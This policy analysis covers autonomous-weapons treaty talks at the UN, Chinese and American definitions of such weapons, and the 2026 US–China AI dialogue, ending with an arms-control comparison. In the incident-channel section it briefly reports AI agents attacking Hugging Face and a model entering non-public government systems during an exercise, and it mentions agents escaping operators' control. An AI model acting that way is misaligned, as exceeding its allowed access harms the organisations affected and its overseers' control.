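American diplomats have argued under several presidents that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. The Biden administration nevertheless voted for UN General Assembly resolutions on them in 2023 and 2024, which called for further discussion without committing anyone to a treaty. The Trump administration voted against similar resolutions in 2025 and 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian, Washington would rather leave controls to each country, and the Pentagon has set up its own working group on autonomous weapons.

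### China's five conditions

In April 2018 the Chinese delegation in Geneva said it wanted a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners welcomed the news, since no other permanent member of the Security Council had gone so far. The delegation then made clear that the ban would not cover development. The 1925 Geneva Protocol similarly prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons but let countries stockpile them.

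A Chinese paper that year also listed five characteristics of the weapons in question. China repeated them in 2022 as its definition of "unacceptable" weapons:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough force to kill.
- Full autonomy: no human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started.
- Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of the circumstances or the target.
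- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what people expected.

China would prohibit a weapon only if it met all five conditions, according to *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US Military Academy. A military would have no good reason to want such a weapon, because it could attack its own side and nobody could switch it off. The laws of war also already prohibit indiscriminate attacks, so a treaty on these terms would add very little.

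China would regulate all other autonomous weapons and require "appropriate" human involvement. The Lieber Institute points out that this requirement could allow weapons that a person merely supervises. China also publishes very little about how it reviews new weapons for compliance with the law.

China's position has changed little since 2018. At a UN weapons conference in December 2021, China's envoy, Li Song, called for international rules on military AI and criticised its use "to seek absolute military superiority", as SCMP's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare* reported. In October 2025 China's foreign ministry said again that China supports negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". China wants countries to agree first on what they are regulating.

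Asking for a definition before a ban is reasonable, but it also lets Beijing endorse a treaty in principle while its own definition makes agreement harder. Meanwhile, the Chinese armed forces and defence industry have been investing heavily in robotics and drone swarms, as Kania (2020) describes in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*.

### One drone under two definitions

The Harpy, an Israeli drone that China bought in the 1990s, shows how little either definition would forbid. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles an area until it finds a target. Before launch, its crew choose a search area and load a list of enemy radar signals. The drone flies there, searches for a listed signal, and dives into the radar emitting it. If it detects none, it eventually runs out of fuel or destroys itself. Nobody has to approve the particular radar it hits. Bode et al. (2023) mention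 loitering munitions as weapons that could already count as autonomous.

Now imagine a newer version that looks for armoured vehicles with a camera and image-recognition software. This is a harder task, because a radar announces itself by transmitting, while a tank under a net may resemble a tractor, and a captured or surrendering crew's vehicle looks the same as any other. China's five conditions would apply to the two drones roughly as follows:

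| Condition | Radar hunter | Armoured-vehicle hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Met | Met |
| Full autonomy | Arguably met after launch | Arguably met after launch |
| Impossible to stop | Met only if the crew cannot call it off | Met only if the crew cannot call it off |
| Indiscriminate effect | Not met: it attacks listed signals | Not met: it is built to attack one type of vehicle |
| Evolution | Not met: the list is fixed | Not met, unless it retrains itself in flight |

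Each drone fails to meet at least two of the conditions, so China could build and use either one. Even if the vehicle-hunting drone mistook ambulances for troop carriers in one attack out of ten, it would not meet the fourth condition, because it would be making errors rather than attacking without distinguishing between them.

Under the Pentagon's definition both drones are autonomous weapons, although a lawyer might argue that the Harpy's crew selected a "specific target group" when they loaded the list. Neither drone is prohibited, but the US Army would need senior approval to develop and field them, and the vehicle hunter would probably find it much harder to pass testing. If an operator watched the video and picked out each tank, the vehicle hunter would be semi-autonomous and would not need senior approval. A software setting that let it continue without the operator when the enemy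 jammed its radio would make it an autonomous weapon again.

The American definition is therefore much broader than the Chinese one, but it only determines which weapons need extra paperwork and testing, while China's determines which weapons it would give up. Merging the two would not be easy, because a treaty that banned every weapon meeting the American definition would ban some that both countries have today.

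### How the UN talks work

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, is a general agreement to which members attach protocols on particular weapons. Of the five protocols, one from 1995 banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, which no army had yet used widely. The latest, from 2003, covers unexploded munitions left behind after a war.

Members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They began discussing autonomous weapons informally in 2014, set up a formal group of government experts in 2016, and affirmed 11 guiding principles in 2019. Even then, "a handful of military powers", chiefly Russia and the United States, firmly rejected proposals for a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch.

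In 2023 members told the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts could therefore draft possible rules without any state having agreed to a treaty. Their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft and revised it after each session. By March 2026 it called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. The phrase combines "judgment", the American word, with "control", the word that supporters of a treaty prefer.

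Support for negotiations grew in the meantime. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a good enough basis to start them, and a year later the number had passed 70. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that at the March session Belgium warned delegates against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs until everyone could accept what was left. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after American and Russian objections had weakened it considerably.

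Votes in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, show that few governments openly oppose negotiations. In November 2025 its disarmament committee passed a resolution on the subject with 156 votes in favour. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

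### The November 2026 conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, had to decide what the experts would do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of that year. Their proposal left the negotiators to decide what to prohibit (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who would chair the relevant committee, offered a slower version, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by 2028.

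Russia delayed the start by objecting to the agenda. It had been expected to challenge letting observers such as the European Union speak. The United States then suggested five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). By midweek, Jurist reports, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

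Magnus Løvold, whose newsletter comes from Lex International, an advocacy group for international law, followed how the text changed over the last two days. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives this sequence:

| When | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
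| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| About 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) summarises diplomats' comments to The Guardian that the Russians were filibustering while the Americans were looking for a compromise. This suggests that the United States might have accepted the 2 a.m. text, which still left open whether the result would be binding. But Washington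 got most of what it wanted without blocking anything itself.

Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny. France and Germany's position is puzzling because in October both had joined a call by 50 countries for a strict negotiating mandate. They may have wanted negotiations without committing themselves to the outcome.

The same report lists China among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This was slightly warmer than its abstention a year before, and it put China on the side of the majority. Beijing risked nothing by taking this position, because Russia was certain to object and China had not withdrawn its narrow definition. The conference would have properly tested China's position only if Russia and the United States had dropped their opposition. American delegates mentioned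 that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of such weapons that week, but still resisted a binding treaty.

Under the final mandate, the experts will work through 2027 and 2028, and members will decide the text's legal form once it is written. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026.

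Supporters of a treaty could now leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves. Other governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told The Guardian that such a text can be ready within 15 months. But the United States, China and Russia never joined either treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

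### Voluntary declarations and summits

Washington and Beijing have grown increasingly indifferent to the non-binding alternatives. In February 2023 the United States and China joined about 60 countries in endorsing a general "call to action" at the first summit on responsible military use of AI, which the Netherlands hosted in The Hague. At the summit the United States also launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 governments have since endorsed. Its measures resemble the Pentagon's rules. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of new weapons, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems thoroughly, and keep the ability to switch off any that behave unexpectedly.

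China did not endorse the American declaration. It had played no part in writing the text, and endorsing it would have meant adopting a rival's domestic policy as an international standard. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States accepted the "blueprint" that China declined to sign. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

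The text in A Coruña was voluntary and mostly asked for things the Pentagon already does, such as testing, training and clear chains of command. The Trump administration's refusal therefore reflected its general dislike of international rules on AI, which it also expressed at the UN in December 2025, more than a wish to protect any weapon. Beijing's reasons are harder to establish. Both countries had signed the same vague text three years earlier, but neither signed in A Coruña, while support for binding rules was growing elsewhere.

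### Jamming, speed and a war over Taiwan

Russia and Ukraine jam the radio links of each other's drones along the whole front. A pilot who loses the video feed a few hundred metres from a tank usually loses the drone. Engineers on both sides have therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of attacks that hit from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent.

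A drone of this kind is still semi-autonomous under the American definition, because a person picked the target. But its camera and small processor are most of what it would need to pick targets itself. According to ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances but are not yet widely used.

Drones can resist jamming without being autonomous. Both armies also fly drones that a person controls through a thin fibre-optic cable, which unwinds behind the drone and cannot be jammed. But the cable usually limits the range to a few tens of kilometres, too short to cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest.

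American planning for Taiwan depends increasingly on large numbers of cheap drones. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years to deter China from attacking. It had fielded far fewer by the deadline. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said in 2024 that the aim was to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay an invasion until help arrived. China could produce far more drones. Both sides would face jammed radio signals, and neither has enough trained pilots to fly thousands of drones individually.

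In the Middle East, armed forces have mainly used AI to find and rank targets, which officers then approve. Bot Mutiny, again citing The Guardian, reports that American forces hit over 1,000 targets on the opening day of this year's war with Iran, and that the Pentagon aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 100 officers shared that work, each would have six minutes per target. These systems are not autonomous weapons under either the American or the Chinese definition, because a person gives the order. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover them, even though a hurried officer may check very little.

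### The arguments over a ban

The moral case against autonomous weapons applies however well they work. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), told NPR that letting an algorithm decide who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology". On this view, a soldier who kills should at least recognise that the target is a person and have the chance to hold fire.

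One practical argument for rules on autonomous weapons is that the people who use them will often not know whom or what the weapons will hit, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A commander who could not have foreseen an attack is also hard to punish for it, and the weapon itself cannot be tried. Autonomous weapons are also cheap. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that criminals and other private groups can buy or build some of them. Delay also does harm, because each war in which armies use these weapons without rules makes their use seem more normal, a point Bode et al. make about American, Chinese and Russian practice.

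Opponents of a ban reply that the law already forbids the worst cases. A commander may not release any weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether software or a timer sets it off. They also expect machines to do better than people in some situations. A drone does not panic, take revenge or fire first in self-defence, and American diplomats have argued in Geneva that more precise weapons could spare civilians. Crews defending a ship against a salvo of missiles have no time to approve each shot, so a broad ban would put them at risk.

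The strongest objection is that a country could cheat without being detected, because outsiders cannot see whether a drone waits for approval. A country that kept its promise might learn only at the start of a war that its enemy had not. Its own drones would then fail under jamming while the enemy's kept flying. Fear of a more ruthless neighbour can undo even an established ban. Several European countries near Russia have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty for that reason, although landmines are much easier to detect than a change in a drone's software.

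The moral argument has little force against a drone that attacks radars, and the argument about missile defence doesn't justify a drone that hunts people. Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed a rule that reflects this difference. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and would restrict the rest to certain targets, places and lengths of time. The Harpy would probably still be allowed, with a smaller search area. The United States and China would have to give up drones that hunt infantry, even though troops landing on a beach in Taiwan would be one of the first targets a defender wanted to find.

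## The Trump–Xi summits of 2026 and the AI dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at all three of their meetings in 2026. In May they agreed that their governments should hold talks on it, and in September they set up a dialogue and promised an alert channel. After the November meeting the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that a human must be involved in launching any major military operation. China does not appear to have confirmed this. Neither government has published a text of the agreement or rules for the channel, and neither seems to have published an account of the dialogue session due in November. Economic officials lead the talks on both sides, but the armed forces would have to carry out any promise about weapons.

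### Beijing, May

By the time Trump flew to Beijing, AI companies had built models that could find unknown flaws in widely used software faster than anyone could repair them. A criminal gang with such a model could hack banks or power companies in either country. The two governments could therefore discuss a threat they shared without discussing their own weapons.

The two governments' accounts of the visit differ on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft orders, farm exports, rare earths and new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on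 AI* (2026). Guo gave no date or agenda and did not mention weapons or hacking.

The first talks took another four months to arrange. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington to discuss the risks of the most powerful models. Asia Times (2026) listed intellectual property protection as the other main subject. It also reported that some Chinese commentators suspected Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that they expected more American restrictions whatever the talks produced. China had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai.

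### Washington, September

Negotiators settled the main points in New York on 20 September, a few days before the leaders met. Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads China's trade negotiators, were there for an eighth round of economic talks. China's Commerce Ministry later called their conversation the first on AI in the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen about two months later, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

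Trump and Xi adopted both ideas. Late on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry announced the same two measures the next day, using the term "AI" instead of "SI".

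The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Chinese officials have not used the term. The White House may have presented Trump's preference as a joint decision, which is a reason for some caution about later American accounts of what Xi accepted.

In September, Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times.

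### Shenzhen, 19 November

The third meeting lasted about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, so they can hardly have discussed AI in much detail. Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of SI and would not allow it.

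Bessent was much more specific on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne quotes three versions of the agreement from that interview:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version would rule out much of what both armed forces already do. A warship's automatic guns, for example, could not fire at an incoming missile until someone had approved the shot. The second version would let the guns fire without approval, if shooting down a missile does not count as a "major" action. The third covers only the start of an operation and would let armed forces automate almost everything afterwards. Bessent was probably paraphrasing a conversation, because an official who had agreed wording would normally repeat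 it.

The two sides' accounts of the three meetings compare as follows:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The White House fact sheet does not mention AI | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | An "SI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November |
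| | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| | Both sides will say "super intelligence" | The ministry keeps the term "AI" |
| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", undefined (Trump, on NBC) | The two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks |
| | A human must be involved in major military operations (Bessent, on CNBC) | AI should always remain "under human control", with no mention of military use |

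The September accounts match closely on the dialogue and the channel, so officials had probably agreed on the substance beforehand. There is no such match for Shenzhen. Xinhua attributes the sentence about human control to Xi alone, as something the two countries should do, not something they agreed to do. The same article uses "agreed" for another result, the decision to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations.

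Bessent's claim is still plausible. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control, and Xi accepted human control of nuclear launch decisions in 2024. American delegates at the UN weapons talks in Geneva also mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed the subject, though this account too comes from the American side. Most likely, Xi repeated China's general position and the Americans understood it as a promise about military operations. But Xi may have made the promise, and Beijing may not have wanted to publish a military commitment before its armed forces had settled what it meant.

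The leaders did put other things in writing that day. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that repeated that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarizes its contents as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war, a list that does not include AI. Russia has opposed rules on autonomous weapons at the UN, so a declaration that needed Putin's approval was a poor place for the AI promise. But Trump and Xi could have issued a single sentence of their own, as Xi and Joe Biden in effect did in 2024 by publishing almost the same words.

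### The November session

Both governments had said the next exchange in the dialogue would take place by the end of November. In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary did not list either subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

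As of 17 November neither government had announced a separate date for the session, and neither appears to have published a list of participants or any decisions since. Bessent was due to travel to Shenzhen with Trump and had said in September that senior officials would take up AI there, so the session may have been a conversation on the sidelines of the summit. It may also have been postponed. The only known conversation in the dialogue so far is the one between Bessent and He in September, and working-level experts have published no results.

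### What the incident channel covers

In September Bessent said he wanted the two sides to reach a common understanding of the main dangers, such as non-state actors, including hackers, and AI agents that escape their operators' control. In November he described the channel as a way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models.

Little else is public. Neither government has said which office will run its end of the line, what makes an incident serious enough to report, or what the other side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article in which Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

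Two recent cases show how hard it will be to set the threshold. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Bessent blamed the management of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Separately, OpenAI said that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June. The company said it had found no evidence that anyone's personal records were accessed.

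Both cases involved American models and could count as serious, but neither had a Chinese victim. Washington would have no need to tell Beijing about them if the channel exists to prevent war, but they are the kind of incident it should report if the purpose is to help both countries learn how models fail. American officials might hesitate, because a report would reveal weaknesses in an American company's controls to its main foreign competitor.

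A similar failure that hit a Chinese power company would be much more urgent. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American computers and have to decide whether the US government had ordered it. A message within the hour could help, but OpenAI would probably know what had happened before anyone in Washington did. The channel therefore depends on how fast companies report to their own governments, a question neither side has addressed in public.

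Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder it.

### What the unofficial experts proposed

Two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published more detailed proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) about two weeks before the Washington summit. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wrote an American view, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wrote a separate Chinese one. AsiaOne carried a Reuters report on the proposals, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

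Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. The rule would make any such attack a human decision, but it would not protect those systems from attack, since a general could still order one.

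Jiang wanted explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the term for very different amounts of automation. Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen understanding illustrate the problem.

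Jiang's last proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might detect a probe and automatically strike back at the computers it came from. The other country's software might treat this as a new attack and respond, and the exchange could grow before any official had looked at it. Over a hotline, one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message would be useful because officials could send it before they knew what had happened.

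Even that message might have to wait for a decision by China's leaders. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University wrote in January that this "may take days if not longer".

Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. Of the proposals, the hotline is the closest to the September agreement. But Jiang proposed a military line, while Bessent's examples mostly concern commercial models and criminals. Nothing the two governments have published includes Sisson's rule on cyberattacks. Bessent's account of Shenzhen might cover an attack on nuclear command, if that counts as a major military operation.

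### Why the Treasury leads

Under Biden, White House and State Department officials led the American side of the only AI talks with China. Bessent leads now mainly because the new talks grew out of trade negotiations. Bessent and He Lifeng were already meeting regularly about tariffs, had their leaders' trust and could add a subject without setting up a new delegation. China's Commerce Ministry said in September that follow-up work would stay within the same economic and trade consultations.

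Washington also had no obvious alternative. It has no single office for AI arms control and splits the work among several bodies, including the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon, according to AsiaOne. In China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI as well as nuclear weapons and missiles, but the country's lead negotiator in the new dialogue is its trade chief.

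This arrangement suits commercial and criminal matters better than military ones. Economic officials regularly deal with companies and can discuss how to test a commercial model or trace a criminal group's payments, but they do not write launch procedures or rules for drones. If Trump and Xi did agree on human involvement in major operations, the Pentagon and the People's Liberation Army would have to decide what counts as major, who must approve an operation and how much that person needs to know. Neither is known to have started this work. The two defence ministries have their own talks, which have concentrated on safety at sea and the promised memorandum on crisis communication.

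Bessent's authority is limited even on technology, because the Commerce Department writes the rules on chip exports. Bessent had said publicly that he and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, differed over those rules, though he played down the differences after Shenzhen. If a Chinese negotiator offered safety measures in return for chips, Bessent could not deliver the chips alone.

However, Treasury leadership may make the talks more durable, since China signed the August 2022 audit agreement while its military and drug talks with Washington were suspended. But a collapse of the trade truce could now end the AI dialogue too.

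### The disputes alongside

The dispute closest to the AI talks is over the accusation that Chinese companies copy American models. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reported in November that, at talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. Intellectual property was supposed to be on the agenda for the September summit, but reports of the summit mention no agreement on it. The two governments therefore seem to have discussed copying and AI safety in the same talks without making either depend on the other.

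On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 technologies, including some for building AI models and agents. The controls appear to be separate from the AI dialogue. The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse, which overlaps with the dialogue's subject, but neither government has publicly connected the two. If the rules take effect, China will have technology restrictions of its own to bargain with.

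On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a new rule on advanced chips. It covers overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, to stop them from getting remote access to chips they are barred from buying. At a Chinese Foreign Ministry briefing the next day (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*), a reporter said that exporters would need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil. Guo replied that the rule ran "counter to the common understandings between the two countries" and that China would do what was necessary to protect its interests.

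Xi went ahead with the summit anyway. Bessent insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, which he attributed to their efforts to develop their own chips. Washington is thus trying to keep chips separate from AI safety. Beijing has complained about the chips but has not so far made them a condition for talks, although the dispute soured the 2024 Geneva meeting.

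The United States and nine other countries caused further friction the same week by signing a declaration on AI. When a reporter asked whether this would affect the coming summit, Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but did not threaten the meeting.

The talks on tariffs and rare earths share negotiators with the AI talks, but the published results treat them as separate bargains. The September summit extended the trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. The new Board of Trade, which is working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction, first met by video on 13 November. China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025 in response to American tariffs. In May 2026 it promised to address American shortages. In September, according to Wu, the White House was still working towards what it called "appropriate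 levels" of shipments. The leaders left the tariff cuts and probably the future of the truce to the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Neither side has said whether it will try to put the military understanding in writing there.

The dispute over Taiwan could do the most damage to the AI dialogue. In Shenzhen, Xi raised Taiwan in the same conversation as AI and said the United States should "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to relations. In September a White House review was holding up more than $14 billion of arms for Taiwan, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington. Trump had called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". Nobody has publicly tied the arms package to the AI talks, but China suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. If Trump approves the package, Beijing will have to decide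 whether to treat the AI dialogue as arms control or as trade.

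## What the cases have in common and which AI bans could be agreed quickly

Of six AI rules that the United States and China might adopt, two could probably come within months: a ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, and a duty to report serious AI incidents. Neither would cost either country much, and neither would need inspectors. A ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people would change far more about how the two countries fight, and it is the least likely to come soon. The earlier agreements help to explain why:

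| Agreement | What prompted it | Time taken | Who settled the details | How each side checked | When relations soured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | 6 months | Diplomats, then technical agencies | Test messages | Stayed open |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Fallout, the Cuban crisis, rivalry with China | 10 days, after 5 years of technical work | Scientists, then special envoys | Aircraft and listening posts | Held, though both sides overlooked leaks |
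| ABM Treaty and missile freeze, 1972 | Cost of the arms race, a summit date | 2½ years | A private channel and two delegations | Satellites and a standing commission | ABM Treaty lasted until the US withdrew in 2002 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Collisions | 7 months of talks, 4 years after the US proposal | Naval officers | Crews saw breaches themselves | Yearly reviews continued |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Weapons of little use to a nuclear power | Over 2 years | Diplomats | No checks | Soviet Union cheated almost from the start |
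| US–China military channels, 1998–2015 | Dangerous encounters | Years of American requests | Defence ministries | Yearly reviews | China suspended talks and left calls unanswered |
| Commercial hacking promise, 2015 | Threat of sanctions before a summit | 4 days, after 2 years of pressure | Security officials | No agreed checks | Eroded by 2018 |
| Fentanyl class ban, 2018–19 | Threat of tariffs | 5 months, after years of technical contact | Drug regulators | US customs seizures | Ban stayed, joint work stopped for 15 months |
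| Audit access, 2022 | Threat of delisting | 4 months, after a decade of talks | Financial regulators | Inspections | Continued |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Last Biden–Xi summit | A year of diplomacy | Officials preparing the summit | No checks | Neither withdrawn nor developed |

### Preparation, deadlines and quarrels

Almost every quick deal followed long preparation. The main exception is the hotline, which limited no weapons. Some of the groundwork for AI exists. The unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection of essays from Tsinghua (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The dialogue's glossaries and accident scenarios would help with drafting, but it has produced nothing like the 1958 Geneva experts' findings on what each side can detect.

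A summit date pushes officials to agree on a statement, but it does little to turn that statement into a rule. After the Buenos Aires dinner, Chinese drug regulators used their legal power to write a ban, but after Lima no working body took up the leaders' promise. Deadlines also push officials to act without a summit, as the one in the American delisting law did.

Frightening accidents prompt agreements less reliably than the hotline and the naval rules might suggest. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the Cold War's false alarms did much to make governments more open to arms control. A serious AI accident might not do so either, especially if the government responsible could keep it secret.

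When relations worsened, China usually suspended cooperation that Washington wanted more than Beijing did, and kept commitments that were already Chinese law or that its companies needed. The American and Soviet navies kept holding talks through much worse quarrels. Their ships shadowed each other on fairly equal terms, whereas American and Chinese forces encounter each other off China's coast. AI may be closer to the Soviet case, since a model that escaped human control could originate in either country and cause damage in the other.

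The ten cases cannot show how often such talks fail, because all ten ended in some kind of agreement. Most attempts to limit arms never produce an agreement.

### Why arms control is rare

An arms race costs both sides money, so both should prefer a deal that leaves them equally strong for less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a trade-off between transparency and security prevents most such deals. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but in their account a government could remove this fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. It usually refuses because the inspectors would also learn things that help an enemy, such as where a base is weakly defended.

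Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for future gains, the arming state will keep a deal without inspections if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state spots a programme that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the deal can offer for compliance, and the cheating state loses it if it is caught or its new weapon becomes known. G is what that state would gain from the weapon, and k is the cost of trying to build it.

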